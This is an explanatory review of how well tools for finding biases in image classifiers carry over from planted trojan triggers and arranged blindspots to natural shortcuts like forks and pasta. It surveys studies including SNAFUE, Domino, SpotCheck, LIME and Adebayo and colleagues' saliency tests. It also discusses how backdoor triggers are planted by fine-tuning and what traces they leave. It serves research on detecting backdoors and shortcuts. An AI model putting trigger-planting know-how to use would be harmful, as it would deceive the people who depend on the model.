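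Extending the earlier pasta example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the look of the food is a feature of size 1, the fork a feature of size 3 and the plate a feature of size 2, and all three agree with the label in every training photograph. The maximum-margin weights are the feature sizes divided by the sum of their squares, 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. The fork then supplies 9/14 of the score, the plate 4/14 and the food 1/14. If a photograph shows pasta with a fork but no plate, the plate's contribution is reversed and y·score is (1 + 9 − 4)/14, or about 0.43, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly.

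Suppose a developer discovers the fork shortcut and edits the fork out of every photograph. The weights become the remaining sizes divided by their sum, 1 + 4 = 5, so the plate supplies four fifths of the score and the food one fifth. On pasta without a plate, y·score is now 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so removing the shortcut has made the network misclassify an image it previously got right.

*Peel, Don't Whack* notes that any collection of edited pictures covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field has lacked a theory of when removing one shortcut makes a model depend more on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers often check only whether a model avoids the shortcuts they already know about. A network could pass that check and still rely on the plate.

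Shortcuts may also weaken one another. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing dependence on several shortcuts at once, suggests that combining strong and weak shortcuts led a model to rely less on the strong ones. It offers this as one of several possible explanations for its results and describes the effects of such interactions as unknown. If the suggestion is right, a fork in an ordinary dataset might be a weaker cue than it would be alone, and harder for a tool to find.

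The trojaned network contains 16 triggers, each with its own target label. "Cicada" has one planted cue, the fork, along with its natural cues and any plates or tables that appeared with the forks. A tool therefore gets full credit for revealing the fork alone. In an ordinary food classifier, a developer who stopped at the fork might fix the wrong cue first. Experimenters can plant two cues for the same label without making any label wrong, as UrbanCars shows, so a test of debugging tools could include this difficulty.

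### Planting by fine-tuning

Casper and colleagues added the trojans to a network that was already trained, whereas a network learns its natural biases during its ordinary training. Research on language models suggests that this difference can matter. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences in activations revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened these traces. The trojaned image classifier resembles the mixed case, because it was fine-tuned on all of ImageNet with only about 1% of the photographs altered. Any traces might therefore be faint, but the language model result does not show how faint they would be in an image classifier. Such traces would be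 most useful to tools that compare the trojaned network with the original.

### A comparison that could settle the matter

Experimenters could compare planted and natural associations by using the same cue for both. After identifying the ImageNet photographs that contain forks, they could train one network on the ordinary data, one on photographs selected so that forks predict pasta more reliably, and one on data in which some of the fork photographs are labeled "cicada". They should train all three from scratch, so that signs of fine-tuning don't distinguish one network from the others.

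The fork would also need to have about the same effect on each network. The experimenters could run each network on the same photographs of forks without food, measure how much the fork raises the score for its associated label, and adjust the number of selected or relabelled photographs until the effects matched. Khaddaj and colleagues' curve g(k) would show how the effect grows with the number of photographs, but training 100,000 networks on ImageNet would take far more computation than it did on CIFAR-10. A few dozen networks trained with different numbers of fork photographs might estimate the curve well enough.

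People who did not know the cue would then use the same tools on all three networks. If they found the fork about equally often in each, the strength of the association would matter more than its origin, and a planted fork would be a fair substitute for a natural one. If they found it much more often in the cicada network, relabelling would have made the test too easy. If they succeeded with the selected photographs but not with the ordinary ones, that would suggest the experimenters' choices had some other effect. Further versions could change one thing at a time, such as adding a plate as a second cue or planting the fork by fine-tuning.

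Denain and Steinhardt's comparison of backdoors with printed numbers comes closest to testing this. But the two cues also differed in appearance and in how many training pictures contained them, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results was due to the labels.

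## Whether success on planted biases carries over to natural ones

A tool that helps people find the fork trigger in the cicada network may not help a developer find the biases of an ordinary food classifier. A direct test would run the same tools on planted triggers and on natural biases, and score them in the same way. No published study seems to have done this in full, but several have done part of it. Their results suggest that a tool's success rate falls sharply as the test becomes more realistic, and that the ranking of tools is only partly preserved.

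Developers have reason to care both whether planted triggers rank tools correctly and whether detection rates on them match those on natural biases. Suppose tool A finds 80% of planted triggers and 30% of natural biases, while tool B finds 50% and 15%. A developer who chose A for its test score would have the better tool. But if they ran A on a classifier, found nothing and released it, they would be relying on a tool that misses 70% of natural biases, when its test score would suggest 20%.

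### SNAFUE on an ordinary network

SNAFUE, one of the better tools in the trojan test, uses synthetic patches to look up real pictures that affect a network in a similar way. Casper and colleagues also ran it on a ResNet-18 without trojans to look for copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one real picture onto another makes the network give a particular wrong label. Three earlier studies had produced nine working attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, and each time a person had to interpret a tool's output, guess a feature and try it out.

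SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help. In most cases they resembled the features earlier researchers had found, and some were new. The nine attacks are a small test with answers that were known but not planted. The test favours SNAFUE, though, because it includes only weaknesses that people had already exposed by pasting pictures. Three of the nine also came from earlier work by Casper, whose technique SNAFUE extends.

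Casper and colleagues then paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most readily confused with it. They found ten patches for each pair, or 50,000 in all, each covering about 15% of a photograph. They measured a patch's success as the share of photographs that received the target label with the patch, minus the share that received it without. The difference was at least 50 percentage points for 3,451 of the patches (6.9%).

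SNAFUE's low success rate seems to reflect how hard it is for a small patch to outweigh the main subject of a picture. In a control that used patches cut from the middle of photographs of the target class, only 10.4% worked at least half the time. Even a piece of a real carton seldom makes the network label an envelope "carton". SNAFUE's patches worked about two thirds as often as the control patches, although SNAFUE excludes pictures that the network itself might label as the target.

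The control doesn't show how often an arbitrary picture would have the same effect. The network already tended to confuse the two classes in each pair, so covering part of an envelope with anything might sometimes change the network's answer to "carton". A second control, with randomly chosen pictures screened in the same way, would show how much of the 6.9% is due to the content of the patches.

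The results were much weaker for classes that have little in common. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of 1,000 real pictures fooled the network at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. The trojan test is closer to this harder case, since a smiley has to make the network label photographs of almost anything as "bullfrog". The experimenters planted a trigger strong enough to do this, but few real objects may have such an effect on an ordinary network, in which case even a good tool would find little.

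### Dataset bias and other failures

Some of SNAFUE's discoveries closely resemble the link between forks and food. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes "carton", and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to dataset bias. This explanation is plausible, since cats like to sit in boxes and most tricycle riders are children. Counting the cats in the training photographs labelled "carton" would be a simple way to check it.

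They explain other errors by the way the network represents pictures. Black and white birds made it output "killer whale", parallel lines "spatula", and red or orange cars "fiddler crab". Photographs of fiddler crabs presumably contain few cars, so the network may instead confuse the two because it computes similar numbers for things of the same colour and roughly the same shape.

The difference affects what a developer should do. Adding photographs of cartons without cats might weaken the association between cartons and cats, but there may be no misleading photographs of fiddler crabs to balance. The difference also limits the trojan test, because a natural feature trojan imitates a dataset bias. A tool's success at finding the fork trigger is therefore not much evidence that it would find the confusion between cars and crabs.

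Describing these failures may also take different abilities from naming a planted trigger. Casper and colleagues used one program to caption the patches and ChatGPT to summarise what the captions had in common. This worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white objects and the red cars, the summaries included the objects but not the colours that mattered, and for the parallel lines ChatGPT found no common theme. Planted triggers such as a fork or a strawberry are easy for people to name, so testing on them would make such a program look more useful than it is.

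### How Domino groups errors

Researchers have often tested slice discovery on errors they arranged in advance. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a new method and a large test of this kind.

Domino first uses CLIP, the pair of networks that match pictures with text, to convert each photograph into a list of numbers z. Photographs of similar things get similar lists. It then assumes that the photographs fall into a fixed number of groups. Each group has a typical appearance, a typical mix of correct labels y and a typical mix of answers ŷ from the classifier. The model's score for a photograph is the sum over all groups of

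P(group) · P(z | group) · P(y | group)^γ · P(ŷ | group)^γ

and the program adjusts the groups to make the product of the scores for all the photographs as large as possible. The constant γ determines how much the labels and answers count compared with appearance. If it is zero, Domino groups photographs only by what they look like.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a photograph of pasta without a fork "other", and the photograph looks equally typical of two equally common groups of pasta photographs. The classifier answers "other" for 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. With γ = 1, the photograph is eight times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, and with γ = 2 it is 64 times as likely. Photographs that look alike and receive the same wrong answer therefore end up in the same group.

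To describe a group of images, Domino averages their CLIP embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Subtracting the class average keeps Domino from describing every group of pasta pictures as "pasta".

### How Domino did on arranged errors

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model was known to do badly. The data came from ImageNet, CelebA, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings the slice was a rare subclass that made up 1% to 10% of its class. In others the researchers put wrong labels on up to 30% of a subclass. In the rest they selected the data so that the label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute.

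The selected correlations are the most similar to the natural one between forks and food, because the pictures and labels are real and only the strength of the correlation is artificial. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a trained model only if it was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere. This avoids testing a tool on a bias that the model never learned, but it also excludes weaker biases.

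Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 points more than earlier methods. On correlation slices in ordinary photographs, however, a much simpler method outperformed Domino's way of grouping pictures. It sorts the photographs by correct label and by the classifier's answer, so all the pasta that the classifier called "other" goes into one group. If the classifier relies on forks, that group will consist largely of pasta without forks, and a more complex tool can add little. The simple method would probably do worse on an ordinary classifier, where errors caused by blur, odd angles and several biases all end up in the same group.

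One advantage seen with simulated errors also disappeared with the more realistic errors of trained models. A trained model may have weaknesses that the researchers don't know about, and a tool that finds one gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models' answers, scattering the errors outside the chosen slice at random. They measured what share of the ten pictures a tool placed most firmly in a group belonged to the slice. With simulated answers and ordinary photographs, the average was 57% when Domino used CLIP's numbers, 9 points more than when it used those of a network trained only on images. With trained models, there was no difference between the two.

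Domino described the correlation slices in natural images fairly well. For 41.0% of them, the phrase it ranked first among thousands was the slice's name or a synonym. The slices came from categories already named in the datasets, so this figure may overstate how well Domino would describe a bias that nobody has named.

### SpotCheck: from drawings to photographs

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) come closest to a direct comparison in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They ran four slice discovery tools on simple drawings and then on photographs. They define a blindspot as a group of images that share a property people can recognise and on which the classifier does much worse.

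The researchers built a generator called SpotCheck to make the drawings. It produces shapes that vary in features such as size, colour and texture, and a ResNet-18 is trained to detect whether a square is present. To create a blindspot, the researchers chose a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and gave every training drawing with that combination the wrong label. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. The researchers therefore knew all the blindspots and could count false alarms as well as misses.

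Each tool returned up to ten groups of drawings. A group matched a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's drawings were in the blindspot, and a tool found a blindspot if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of the blindspot's drawings. Combining groups is fair because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras.

For the photographs, Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with the objects marked. A network might have to detect whether a picture contained an animal, with "zebras" and "elephants with people" as its blindspots. The researchers again created the blindspots by mislabelling training pictures. Real photographs were less predictable, however, and the networks learned all the intended blindspots in only 65 of 90 cases. The table covers those 65. Because the task was harder, the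 researchers lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Tool | Blindspots found, drawings | False alarms, drawings | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every tool scored 26 to 65 percentage points lower on photographs than on drawings, even with the easier thresholds. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the networks trained on COCO probably had natural blindspots too, and a tool would have received no credit for reporting one. For the same reason, nobody could count false alarms on the photographs. Still, Plumb and colleagues warn against taking the scores on drawings as estimates of performance on realistic images.

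The ranking carried over better. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed, came first both times, and Barlow came last. But Spotlight went from 15 points ahead of Domino to 24 points behind it. The researchers traced this partly to Domino's use of CLIP, which was trained on images more like COCO's photographs than like drawings of squares. Five of the six pairs of tools kept their order. With four tools, chance alone would produce at least that much agreement one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that rankings carry over.

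The effect of making the problem harder did carry over from drawings to photographs. The tools generally found a smaller share of a network's blindspots when it had more of them, and most had more trouble with narrow blindspots, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras. An ordinary network may have many narrow blindspots. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, used models with a single planted blindspot and may therefore have made the tools look too good.

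### What SpotCheck leaves open

The photographs in this comparison are natural, but Plumb and colleagues created the blindspots by mislabeling training pictures. They chose this method because it was the most reliable way to create the blindspots they wanted, and they say it remains an open question whether such blindspots differ from natural ones.

A natural bias probably makes a classifier fail less often than a planted one does. In the drawings, the classifier failed almost completely inside a blindspot. A classifier that relies on forks will usually still recognise some pasta without them, so its errors are mixed with correct answers on very similar pictures. PlaneSpot groups images partly by the classifier's confidence in the right label, and that confidence would separate blindspot images from the rest less cleanly if the classifier failed on only 40% of them. The researchers also tuned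 each tool's settings on 20 additional networks whose blindspots they knew, which a developer looking for unknown biases can't do.

Plumb and colleagues also looked briefly at natural blindspots. PlaneSpot reduces each image to a point on a two-dimensional map, and they drew such maps for several large datasets in which earlier work had documented blindspots. Several of these blindspots stood apart from the other images, but many appeared as small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering program, such as the one PlaneSpot uses, would be unlikely to pick out. Although they judged the maps by eye and did not compute a score, this is their most direct evidence on natural biases, and it suggests that PlaneSpot would find a smaller share of them than the 48% it found of planted ones.

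Researchers have continued to use the drawings to compare tools. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), for instance, compares a newer method with PlaneSpot on its own version of SpotCheck. Plumb and colleagues suggest another test, in which people look at a tool's groups and write down what they think the classifier gets wrong, such as "zebras outside". Researchers would then collect new pictures of zebras outside and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. This test would work on natural biases and with any kind of tool, but it would not reveal what the tool had missed.

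### Using gradients to find biased concepts

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) tested one method on both pictures with pasted backgrounds and real portraits. The method first cuts patches from the pictures that a network assigns to a class. It then breaks the network's activations on these patches into about ten recurring concepts, so that each patch is roughly a weighted sum of these concepts. One concept might respond to tomato sauce and another to forks.

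For each of the network's mistakes, the program then computes a small change to the activations that would make the correct answer more likely, and checks which concepts the change switches on or off. If the network relies on forks to recognize pasta, the change should switch the fork concept on when the network has missed pasta without a fork, and switch that concept off when it has mistaken a fork without pasta for pasta. The bias score is the average of how often each happens. If the first happened for 70% of the missed pasta and the second for 50% of the false alarms, the score would be 0.6. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as a bias.

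They tested this on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA portraits are real, but the researchers selected the training set so that hair colour and gender correlated at 0.95. The first two rows of the table show how strongly a concept's presence correlated with the known cue, on a scale from 0 to 1, counting only statistically significant correlations. The last three rows show accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures.

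| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the cue, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Correlation with the cue, other pairs | 0.154 | 0.124 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original network | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| After removing flagged concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| After removing random concepts | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The method clearly found the pasted backgrounds, but on the portraits, the concepts it flagged matched gender barely better than the other concepts did. Vitry and colleagues think this is because the visual cues to gender are spread over the whole face, while their method analyzes patches. The flagged concepts seemed to respond to the shape and length of the hair, which are partial clues to gender. The weaker match may therefore depend more on the type of cue than on whether someone planted it. A compact natural cue, such as a fork, might be as easy to find as a pasted background.

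Removing the flagged concepts also helped on CelebA, with a gain of 10.4 percentage points in the worst group. It is less certain that the gain came from finding the right concepts. The result for random concepts has a standard error of 17.9 points, so removing them might do just as well on average. The difference between flagged and random concepts is much clearer on Waterbirds.

The threshold is another weak point, because Vitry and colleagues chose 0.55 after looking at Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, where they already knew the bias. They report that no concept scored above 0.7 for networks trained on unbiased digits, so a score between 0.55 and 0.7 could be a false alarm.

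### Removing pieces of unaltered photographs

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* instead looks for biases in ImageNet's unaltered validation photographs. A vision transformer divides a photograph into 196 small squares, called tokens, and can process the picture even if some are missing. The method removes one square at a time and records how far the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Because the square is removed rather than covered, there is no grey or black patch for the network to react to.

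ImageNet's organisers drew boxes around the objects, so the method can compare the effects of removing squares inside and outside the box. One of its two scores divides the largest effect outside the box by the largest inside. If removing a square of ice rink lowers the confidence in "puck" by 8 points, and removing the puck lowers it by 2, the score is 4. A score above 1 is supposed to indicate a spurious correlation.

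The study applied this to three networks with the same design but different training. On 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for the network trained in the ordinary way with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the two first trained without labels, each by a different method. On 12,458 photographs that at least one network misclassified, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, in the same order. The method also identified watermarks as influential in some pictures.

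Nobody planted these cues, so there is no list of right answers, but the results can be compared with earlier catalogues. Among correctly classified photographs, the classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest average scores for every network. Singla and Feizi's workers had judged all five neurons they examined for "space bar" to be spurious, and Neuhaus and colleagues had concluded that their network never learned to recognise a puck. Agreement between such different methods is some evidence that the token method finds natural biases.

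However, part of the agreement may come from the size of the objects. A ping-pong ball may fill a single square, leaving 195 outside the box, so the largest effect would almost always be outside even if the effects were random. The study's other score compares the average effects instead. For the network with ordinary training, the score based on the largest effects was higher for the smallest objects than for the largest (0.88 compared with 0.51), while the score based on averages was lower (0.37 compared with 0.64). The average score also didn't consistently separate right from wrong answers, since for two of the three networks it was slightly higher on the photographs that all three classified correctly.

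The boxes are also sometimes unreliable. In one photograph of rapeseed the box surrounds a few plants, and in another it surrounds the whole field. The study acknowledges that its scores measure reliance on anything outside the box, which is not quite the same as reliance on a spurious cue.

### Searching for associations without labels

In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in vision-language models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. Unusually, they tested their tool on planted, constructed and natural biases. The tool takes a collection of pictures and a query, such as "pasta", and finds the pictures that the model ranks highest. Other models caption every picture in the collection and list the things the captions mention. If forks appear in 30% of the top pictures for "pasta" but 10% of the whole collection, the tool reports a difference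 of 20 percentage points.

The captioning model may have biases of its own. Suppose it mentions a fork in a share α of the pictures that contain one and in a share β of those that don't. The expected difference in mentions is then

(α − β) × the true difference

so if α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. The direction is still right as long as α is larger than β. Parent and colleagues conclude that a biased captioner does not reverse the direction of an association, apart from sampling error. But the derivation assumes that α and β are the same for the top pictures as for the rest. If the captioner is more likely to notice a fork next to a prominent plate of pasta, it could report a difference where there is none.

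For the planted test, half of a set of television photographs were turned grey, and the set was searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, which would happen about one time in a million if the model had no preference. The test on Waterbirds is less convincing. The tool listed words such as "water" and "trees", but any good captioner would mention the background of those pictures, whether or not the model relied on it.

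For natural biases, Parent and colleagues searched one collection of faces for "person" and checked the results on another. One model favoured smiling people in both. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections. This suggests that the associations come from the models and not just from the first collection, although a captioner with the same tendencies in both could add to the agreement.

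They also compared their tool with versions of Domino and other methods, measuring how well the features each tool found predicted which pictures the model would rank in the top 5%. With 16 features, SPELUNKA's average AUC was 0.93, and on the four main queries it ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.72 to 0.86 for Domino. But features that belong to the object also raise this score. "Bracelet" might help to predict the top results for "jewelry" without being a bias. This version of Domino also differed from the one that Plumb and colleagues tested. It clustered the pictures by appearance alone, because a search has no wrong answers to group. Its lower score is therefore not evidence about how well Domino finds a classifier's natural biases.

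## Whether the tools help people who do not know what to look for

Experimenters who plant a cue often give hints to the people testing the tool. They may choose pictures that show the cue, say which label it affects, or list the possible answers. A developer checking an ordinary food classifier has none of this help and may not know whether anything is wrong. If a tool works only for people who already suspect a particular cue, such as forks, a test with a planted cue can make the tool look more useful than it is.

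### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an early test of this kind on LIME, a saliency method they had developed. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a linear formula to the changes in the classifier's output. It then shows the patches with the most weight in the formula.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

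The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were all correct except for those on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered again.

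The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that explaining individual answers helps people understand a classifier and know when not to trust it, though they acknowledged that the sample was small.

The change is too large to be chance, but LIME may not have caused all of it. Twelve students had mentioned snow before they saw a map, probably because it explained both mistakes. A developer whose test photographs had the same bias as the training set would have no such mistakes to learn from. LIME might still mark the snow, since it would be in every photograph of a wolf, but a rarer cue could be missing from the photographs the developer looks at. If one food photograph in ten shows a fork, there is a 35% chance that ten chosen at random show none.

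The experiment also had no control group, so some students might have thought of snow just from looking at the pictures a second time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later test with huskies and wolves in which a control group saw maps that did not depend on the classifier, in case people try harder when they receive an explanation. All the saliency methods in that test beat the control.

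Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on a text classifier with a bias that nobody had planted. It classified messages about Christianity and atheism, and had learned to use authors' names and details from the message headers. It was right on 94.0% of test messages from the same collection but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of these cues scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the websites. When people without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers, most picked the one that did better on the websites. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a natural bias to people who don't know about it. But LIME's explanations of text consist of words, and a suspicious name is easier to recognise than a highlighted patch of an X-ray.

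### Warning half the participants

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether prior knowledge of the cue matters. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

The researchers added artificial cues to knee X-rays, photographs of ten dog breeds, and hand X-rays that the network had to sort into five stages of development. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in the training pictures of only one class. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if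 no cue made 10% or more switch. The fork trojan would have been too weak to meet the 85% threshold.

They measured how similar two saliency maps looked, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The known-signal score compares the map from a network that relies on the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score means the method can confirm a suspicion that a network relies on that cue.

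The cause-for-concern score compares maps from a cue-reliant network and a normal one on pictures without the cue. Despite the score's name, a high value is bad, because it means the engineer would see nothing in the maps to suggest a problem. The false-alarm score makes the same comparison on pictures with the cue. A high value means a normal network's map may look as suspicious as a faulty one's. A second false-alarm score compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

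The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Saliency method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they also marked it when the network did not use it. On the dog photographs, the gradient method's maps matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag marked therefore could not conclude that the network depended on it. This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which some saliency methods mark regardless of what the network has learned.

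The blurred background was harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps would have been little help even to someone who suspected the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a cue the user doesn't know about. The cause-for-concern scores clearly support this conclusion only for guided backpropagation. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the faulty network's maps looked different from the normal one's. But the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, and an engineer with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

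They also tested TCAV, the tool that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had tried on captioned photographs. The user supplies pictures that illustrate a concept, and TCAV measures how sensitive a label's score is to that concept. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur. When they tested only for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for the faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly, so an engineer would have to think of the tag before TCAV could help find it.

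Two methods reduce this dependence on the user's guesses. A related tool cuts pictures into segments and uses those as concepts, but it separated out the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Nicolson's competition entry tries a long list of words instead. This is a good way to find a fork, because any list of common objects would include one, but the list might not include a hospital tag.

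The third type of explanation ranks the training pictures by how much they influenced the network's error on a given test picture. If the test picture has the tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures have it too. The engineer still has to pick a test picture with the tag and notice what the training pictures have in common. The top-ranked pictures also tend to come from the same class, which could make the network look more reliable than it is.

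Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
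|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the network's answers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty network conclusively, and only when they had been warned. But the explanations seem to have had some effect even without a warning. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only its answers, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. The ranked training pictures lowered the normal network's rating as much as the faulty one's, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart.

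A difference of one point is also weak evidence by itself. Among people who had been warned and saw only the answers, the median was higher for the faulty network than for the normal one. The warning did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad, so prior knowledge may not help with every kind of explanation. Prior knowledge matters most for TCAV, which can only test concepts that someone has chosen.

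*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective when the cue is unknown. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a different comparison for each. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a cue, a person has to notice that evidence and interpret it correctly.

### Forming a suspicion and checking it

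Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this last step with natural errors rather than planted ones. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO's everyday scenes, then ran two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on pictures of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Their baseline was random groups of pictures in which the network had missed the object.

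Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of pictures. For each group, they saw up to 20 pictures, with the errors marked, and wrote down where they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They did not know which tool had produced a group and had no list of possible answers.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find other pictures that might match it, then confirmed the matches by hand. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison set of pictures of the same object. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

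| Groups came from | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. In the earlier study, PlaneSpot found more of the blindspots that Plumb and colleagues planted in COCO photographs than Domino did, which reverses the order. The two studies measured different things, and the gap between the tools in the later one could be due to chance. Still, the reversal is a reason not to choose a tool for developers only by how many planted blindspots it recovers.

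The percentages also depend on what counts as a fault. CLIP tends to find pictures that show the object clearly, so Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to select the comparison set as well. For broccoli, the network was right on 88% of that set but 58% of all the broccoli pictures. A description could therefore count as correct if the network was right on 65% of the matching pictures, even though that is above its overall accuracy on broccoli. When they used the whole class as the comparison set, fewer descriptions counted as correct, but their main conclusions held.

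People often described a group wrongly even when it seemed to make sense. On average, about 13 of the 20 pictures in a tool's group matched the description, compared with about 9 in a random group. But the number of matches barely correlated with whether the description was correct (0.06). Even when at least 15 pictures matched, only 60% of the descriptions were correct.

This can happen because the tools look for errors. Suppose a classifier recognises pasta 70% of the time whether or not there is a fork, and the dataset has 200 pictures of pasta without one. The classifier gets 60 of them wrong, and a tool could put 20 of those in a group. A developer who saw 20 pictures of unrecognised pasta, all without forks, would probably conclude that the classifier relied on forks. Testing it on all 200 pictures would show that the missing fork made no difference.

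Three people described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that came from the two tools. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. A single developer might therefore miss something that a colleague would see. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from this disagreement by discussing several possible explanations.

### Choosing from eight options

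The surveys on the trojaned network gave people much more help, because Casper and colleagues offered eight possible triggers for each set of images. A person has to halve the number of possibilities about ten times to identify one of 1,000 common objects, but only three times to identify one of eight, so the list removed about seventy per cent of the steps.

Some of the correct answers must also have been guesses. If a share k of the participants recognised the trigger and the others guessed at random among the eight options, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/8. A score of 49%, the record before the competition, would then mean that about 42% recognised the trigger. The true share could be lower, because people can use an image to rule out options without recognising anything in it. If they could always narrow the list to two, they would score 50% by guessing, though the options resembled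 each other, which made them harder to rule out.

Participants also knew from the list that there was something to find. Every question about a tool's images concerned a label with a planted trigger, so the surveys could not measure how often people would think they saw a trigger in images for an ordinary label. This matters because the network has 1,000 labels and only 16 planted triggers. Suppose a developer examines images for all the labels and finds 12 of the triggers, but also suspects a fault in 5% of the other 984 labels. Only about a fifth of the developer's 61 suspicions would be planted triggers. Some of the others might be real biases that nobody planted, but the developer would have to check them all.

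A list can also lead people to the wrong answer. Participants who chose "bowl" for the image of spaghetti and grey stripes had to pick one of the options. Without a list, some might have written "spaghetti", which the developer could have tested, and others might have mentioned the stripes.

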